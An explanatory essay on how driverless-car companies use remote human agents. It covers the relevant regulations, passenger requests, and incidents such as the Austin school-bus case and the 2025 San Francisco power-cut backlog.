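Nobody outside these companies knows how often their cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven refused to tell him. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. The mix of questions has changed, but these percentages don't show whether the cars ask fewer of them.

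Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per agent, and 34 rides per agent per hour. These ratios don't show that cars rarely need help, because if each answer took 20 seconds, 70 agents could give 12,600 answers an hour, or about five for every ride.

The Senate office paid more attention to latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from car to agent but 80 in the other direction. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 m in a quarter of a second, so the delay would matter a lot to someone steering it from an office, but it matters much less when the car is waiting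 behind a van. Most of the wait for an answer probably comes from finding a free agent and giving them time to look. Waymo says only that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

### Technical supervisors and remote operators

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a similar role, the technical supervisor, for level 4 cars. This person can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres, but does not have to watch the car constantly.

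The Act covers a case almost exactly like the blocked lane. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first enter a minimal-risk state, normally by stopping somewhere safe. It then proposes manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them. The car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger someone, even if the supervisor specifies it. When the car enters the minimal-risk state, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately. Passengers can also switch off the automated driving themselves, and the car must then stop safely.

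The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022, describes a "remote intervention operator" with a comparable job. The operator may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car proposes but may not drive the car.

California's rules of April 2026 define a remote assistant as someone who gives a car information or advice, or revises its goals, without driving it. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), assistants need a valid driving licence, which can be foreign, and must be able to immobilise the car. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, but this deadline doesn't apply to calls from passengers.

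### What passengers can ask for

Waymo riders can change their destination, add a stop, ask the car to pull over or call support, according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. Support can also help when the car can't determine how to proceed. ABC15 describes an Arizona rider who called support from the back seat after the Waymo got stuck while turning into a lane full of traffic cones.

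The car should respond most quickly to a request to stop, since this may be the passenger's only way out of a ride she no longer wants. It should acknowledge the request at once and say where it will stop. At 50 km/h, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes about seven seconds and 48 m, so any longer delay is mostly time spent finding a suitable place. The car shouldn't stop in a motorway lane just because she asks.

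Sometimes the passenger wants the car to leave. TechSpot describes a woman whose Waymo stopped because of a road-rage incident ahead, and who felt trapped as it escalated. Another rider wished his car had reacted faster to a threat. Waymo has told riders that a car may remain stationary until the police arrive, which may be the opposite of what a frightened passenger wants.

If someone is standing in front of the car, the car should refuse a passenger's request to "drive away" because it would put that person at risk. But if the road behind is clear, reversing might protect everyone. A remote agent can help check the road while staying on the line with the passenger.

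### Spoken instructions

Speech lets passengers make requests that the car has no button for. Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo's Newest Robotaxi* (July 2026) reported that riders could talk to Waymo's latest car during the trip. Designers of such a car still need a rule for which requests may change how it drives.

Research systems already adjust a car's driving in response to remarks. The simulated car in *Drive My Way* followed the vehicle ahead more closely when given aggressive instructions. The risk cut-off in *RESPOND* is close to a refusal rule, but it relies on the system's own risk score. If the car hasn't detected a cyclist, the score may be too low to block a request to go faster.

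A safer rule would depend on who would be worse off if the car complied. The car could accept "slower" or "leave more room" without much checking, as long as it doesn't obstruct fast traffic, because the passenger mainly gives up time. If she says "faster", the car could cancel an earlier request to slow down but never reduce its normal safety margins. If she asks it to cross a solid line, it should pass the question to staff. It should also repeat any new destination back to her before changing course, since it may have misheard her or picked up another passenger's joke.

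### Whose judgement the agent supplies

A remote agent has training, several camera views and some authority to approve a way round an obstacle. The passenger usually has none of these. But the agent doesn't know whether she is in a hurry or happy to wait ten minutes. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, so they have little reason to find out. In Millar's terms, they act as moral proxies for the company rather than the passenger.

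Little is lost if an agent, rather than the passenger, decides whether the car may cross a solid line. The passenger has no special claim to decide how much risk an oncoming driver should face, and an agent who applies the same standard to every ride may be fairer than a passenger in a hurry.

Asking the passenger matters more when the decision is mainly about her. If she feels faint but is awake, whether to go to hospital is her medical decision, and staff who overrule her are acting paternalistically. If she doesn't respond, staff can presume she would want help, as hospitals do with unresponsive patients.

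Many events raise one question for the agent and another for the passenger. When the car is behind the van, the agent can judge whether passing is safe and permissible, and the passenger can say whether she would rather wait, take the longer route or get out and walk. The car can ask both questions at the same time, so asking her needn't delay the agent's answer.

### When the answer is wrong

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were extended, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The month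 before, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars because of similar incidents.

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it does. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but rejecting a wrong answer is much harder when the car asked the question because it was unsure.

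The wording of the question may also have mattered. A German technical supervisor approves a manoeuvre and so knows what the car is about to do, whereas the agent in Michigan was asked only about the bus. The question could have stated the consequence, for example "The car will drive past this bus if you answer no", though this might not have prevented the mistake. A passenger looking out of the window might have corrected the agent, but there was nobody in the car.

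### When the connection fails or every car asks at once

Companies plan for a lost connection by having the vehicle bring itself to safety. Waymo's cars can carry on until they find somewhere to pull over, and Aurora's lorries are meant to pull off the motorway if an agent doesn't respond. This is a sensible fallback for one vehicle, but it works less well when hundreds need help on the same streets.

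That happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The surge in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

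A backlog can build up quickly. If 1,000 cars sent requests at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about seven minutes to reach the last car. Only some agents would have the right certificate, and cars would keep sending new requests.

The State Assembly's paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times and that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Fortune (2025) quoted self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman as calling this an "operational management failure", apparently not a fault in the cars' software.

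More staff would have helped, but answering each car separately may not clear a jam. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the company might have had to free them in a particular order. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes one way to deal with a whole fleet, by letting emergency officials send electronic instructions to clear an area.

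Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, with fewer human checks. This seems reasonable for situations the cars can usually handle themselves, but it would be a bad idea to reduce human checks when the cars encounter school buses.

The car therefore needs a default for each question in case nobody answers. At a dark traffic light, it can go once it has stopped, taken its turn and found the junction clear. At a school bus, it should wait until the stop arms fold in, because the delay is short and a mistake could kill a child.

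After a collision, it is less obvious whether the car should pull over or stay where it is. Waymo designs its cars to pull over with or without an agent's confirmation, and on a fast road a car that stays in its lane may be hit again. But in October 2023, a Cruise self-driving car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. A car that has just hit someone on a city street should stay where it is until a person has checked that nobody is underneath it.
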